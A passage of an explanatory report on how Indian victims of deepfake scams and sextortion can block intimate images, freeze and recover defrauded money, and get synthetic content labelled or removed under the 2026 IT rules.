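6. For intimate images, use an image-matching service. StopNCII serves adults, and Take It Down serves people who were under 18 in the picture.

An image-matching service lets someone block a picture without uploading it. Software on the person's own phone or computer turns the picture into a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint, and sends only the hash. Participating platforms compare it with the hashes of pictures on their sites and can remove or block a match. A victim can use the service before the picture appears online, while a blackmailer is still making threats. The victim needs a copy of the picture, and the service does not cover encrypted chats or websites that have not joined. It may also miss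 a heavily altered copy.

### Freezing money and getting it back

After a call to 1930, the system alerts the bank that received the payment, and that bank can freeze only the money still in the account. If the money has moved to another bank, that bank has to do the same. Fraudsters quickly pass the money through a series of accounts, often rented from other people, and then withdraw it as cash or convert it to cryptocurrency.

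There is no agreed deadline for reporting. Moneylife, an Indian personal-finance magazine, quotes Wagh, who has handled cybercrime cases, as saying that victims should report within the first "golden hour", or at least within four hours. In *No single golden hour*, Patil quotes a police inspector who thinks the idea of one hour is misleading, and the article puts the critical period at 15 to 17 hours. These are practitioners' judgements, and neither source gives recovery rates by hour. They agree that sooner is better, and someone who has missed the first hour should still call. The Bengaluru woman in the Sadhguru case went to the police more than four months after her last payment.

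Banks stop only a small share of the money that Indians report losing to online fraud. Between 2021 and 2025, Indians filed more than 65.89 lakh complaints of online financial fraud and reported losses of more than ₹55,050 crore, according to a minister's reply in parliament reported in *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021* (Ranjan, 2026). That is about ₹83,500 per complaint. Banks had put holds on about ₹8,189 crore, or 15 per cent of the reported losses. The government also says that the system has saved ₹11,158 crore, but that total covers a longer period, up to July 2026.

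Few complaints become police cases. Over the same five years, the police registered about 1.95 lakh first information reports (FIRs), the documents that open a criminal investigation. That is roughly 3 FIRs for every 100 complaints, although one FIR can cover several victims of the same gang.

Victims have to apply to get frozen money back. The government has run an online Money Restoration Module for these refunds since April 2026, according to IMPRI, a Delhi research institute. The New Indian Express' *Cyber fraud victims can now seek online restoration of frozen funds* (2026) explains that victims log in with the acknowledgement number and a one-time password, enter their bank details and upload a copy of their PAN card, the Indian tax identity card. They then wait for confirmation that some of the held money is eligible.

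Victims can recover up to ₹50,000 of their money held in an account without an FIR or court order, according to Free Press Journal's *Relief for cyber scam victims*. For larger amounts, the workflow in the *Cyber Fraud Victim User Manual* from MUCB, an Indian bank, includes both. When a bank cannot tell whose money is left in an account, the manual provides for dividing it among the victims in proportion to what each sent. If one victim had sent ₹60,000 and another ₹40,000 to an account that now held ₹10,000, they would get ₹6,000 and ₹4,000.

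Results from Mumbai suggest that some victims get refunds, mostly of small sums. Apraj reports in *Mumbai Police’s Cybercrime Crackdown* that over two months the police there blocked ₹18.27 crore in 24,860 cases and helped return ₹3.97 crore to 6,096 victims. The average refund was about ₹6,500. Officials considered ₹16.18 crore of the blocked money refundable, so more may have been returned later.

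In June 2026 the home minister, Amit Shah, said that around one lakh people had benefited from the refund module and a companion grievance system, according to ThePrint. The grievance system handles complaints about frozen accounts, so this national count is less precise and can include people who were never defrauded but had their accounts blocked.

### Labels and removal

India's current rules on synthetic media took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover "synthetically generated information", which means sound or pictures created or altered by computer so that they seem real and show a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take as genuine. This paraphrases Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a summary on a government information portal. The definition does not require machine learning, so a convincing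 cheapfake could fall under it, although the rules exclude some kinds of content.

Large social media platforms must ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical measures before publication, and label synthetic content prominently. Services that let people create such content must also embed permanent metadata or identifiers "where technically feasible", according to Rediff's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, deepfakes* (2026). Deccan Herald's *Government tightens rules on AI generated deepfake content* (2026) adds that nobody may remove the labels or metadata afterwards.

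Labels work best when uploaders are honest. A fraudster will declare that a fake is real, and the platform then has to rely on the kind of detector that does badly on new fakes. Screen recording can also strip out a clip's metadata. A missing label is therefore almost no evidence that a clip is real, though a label is good evidence that it is synthetic.

The deadline for removal depends on who asks and why. Vikaspedia gives these limits:

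| Request | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Complaint about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or morphed images | 2 hours |
| Court order, or reasoned notice from an authorised government officer | 3 hours |
| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 36 hours |
| Other grievances | 7 days |

News reports often mention only the three-hour limit, which an ordinary user's complaint does not trigger. The two-hour limit applies when the person shown in the material complains, or someone complains on their behalf. Before the change, this limit was 24 hours, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). A viewer who spots a fake Sadhguru advertisement is not acting for Sadhguru, so must use one of the slower routes. Users who disagree with a platform's decision can appeal to a government-appointed Grievance Appellate Committee.

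Government agencies send removal notices through a portal called SAHYOG and have two detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government sent streaming services and digital news publishers an advisory asking for more care in nine areas, including AI-generated content.

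YouTube's likeness detection helps creators find fakes of themselves. At its launch in October 2025, it was open to creators in YouTube's partner programme, which shares advertising income with channels. A creator provides a government ID and a short video selfie, and the system searches uploads for that face. The creator reviews the matches and can ask for removal, but YouTube decides and may leave up a clip it considers parody.

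At launch the system matched faces but not voices, so it would have missed a channel that used only a cloned voice. People outside the programme can still file a privacy complaint about an AI imitation of themselves, but they have to find the clip first.

Even a court order may not get every copy removed. The Delhi High Court ordered deepfakes of Sudhir Chaudhary taken down from Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, but BOOM found several still available on YouTube. That order came before the three-hour deadline, which may have made platforms quicker to act on the links they receive. Someone still has to find and report each new copy, unless the platform searches for copies itself.
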